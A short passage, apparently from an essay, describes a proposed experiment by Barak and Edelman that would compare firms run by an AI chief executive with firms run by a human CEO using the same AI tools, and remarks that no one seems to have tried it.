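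Barak and Edelman imagined a contest that would be a more direct test than any correlation among people. Researchers could give some firms an AI chief executive and others a human one with the same AI tools, then compare the firms' results over several years. Nobody seems to have done this yet.
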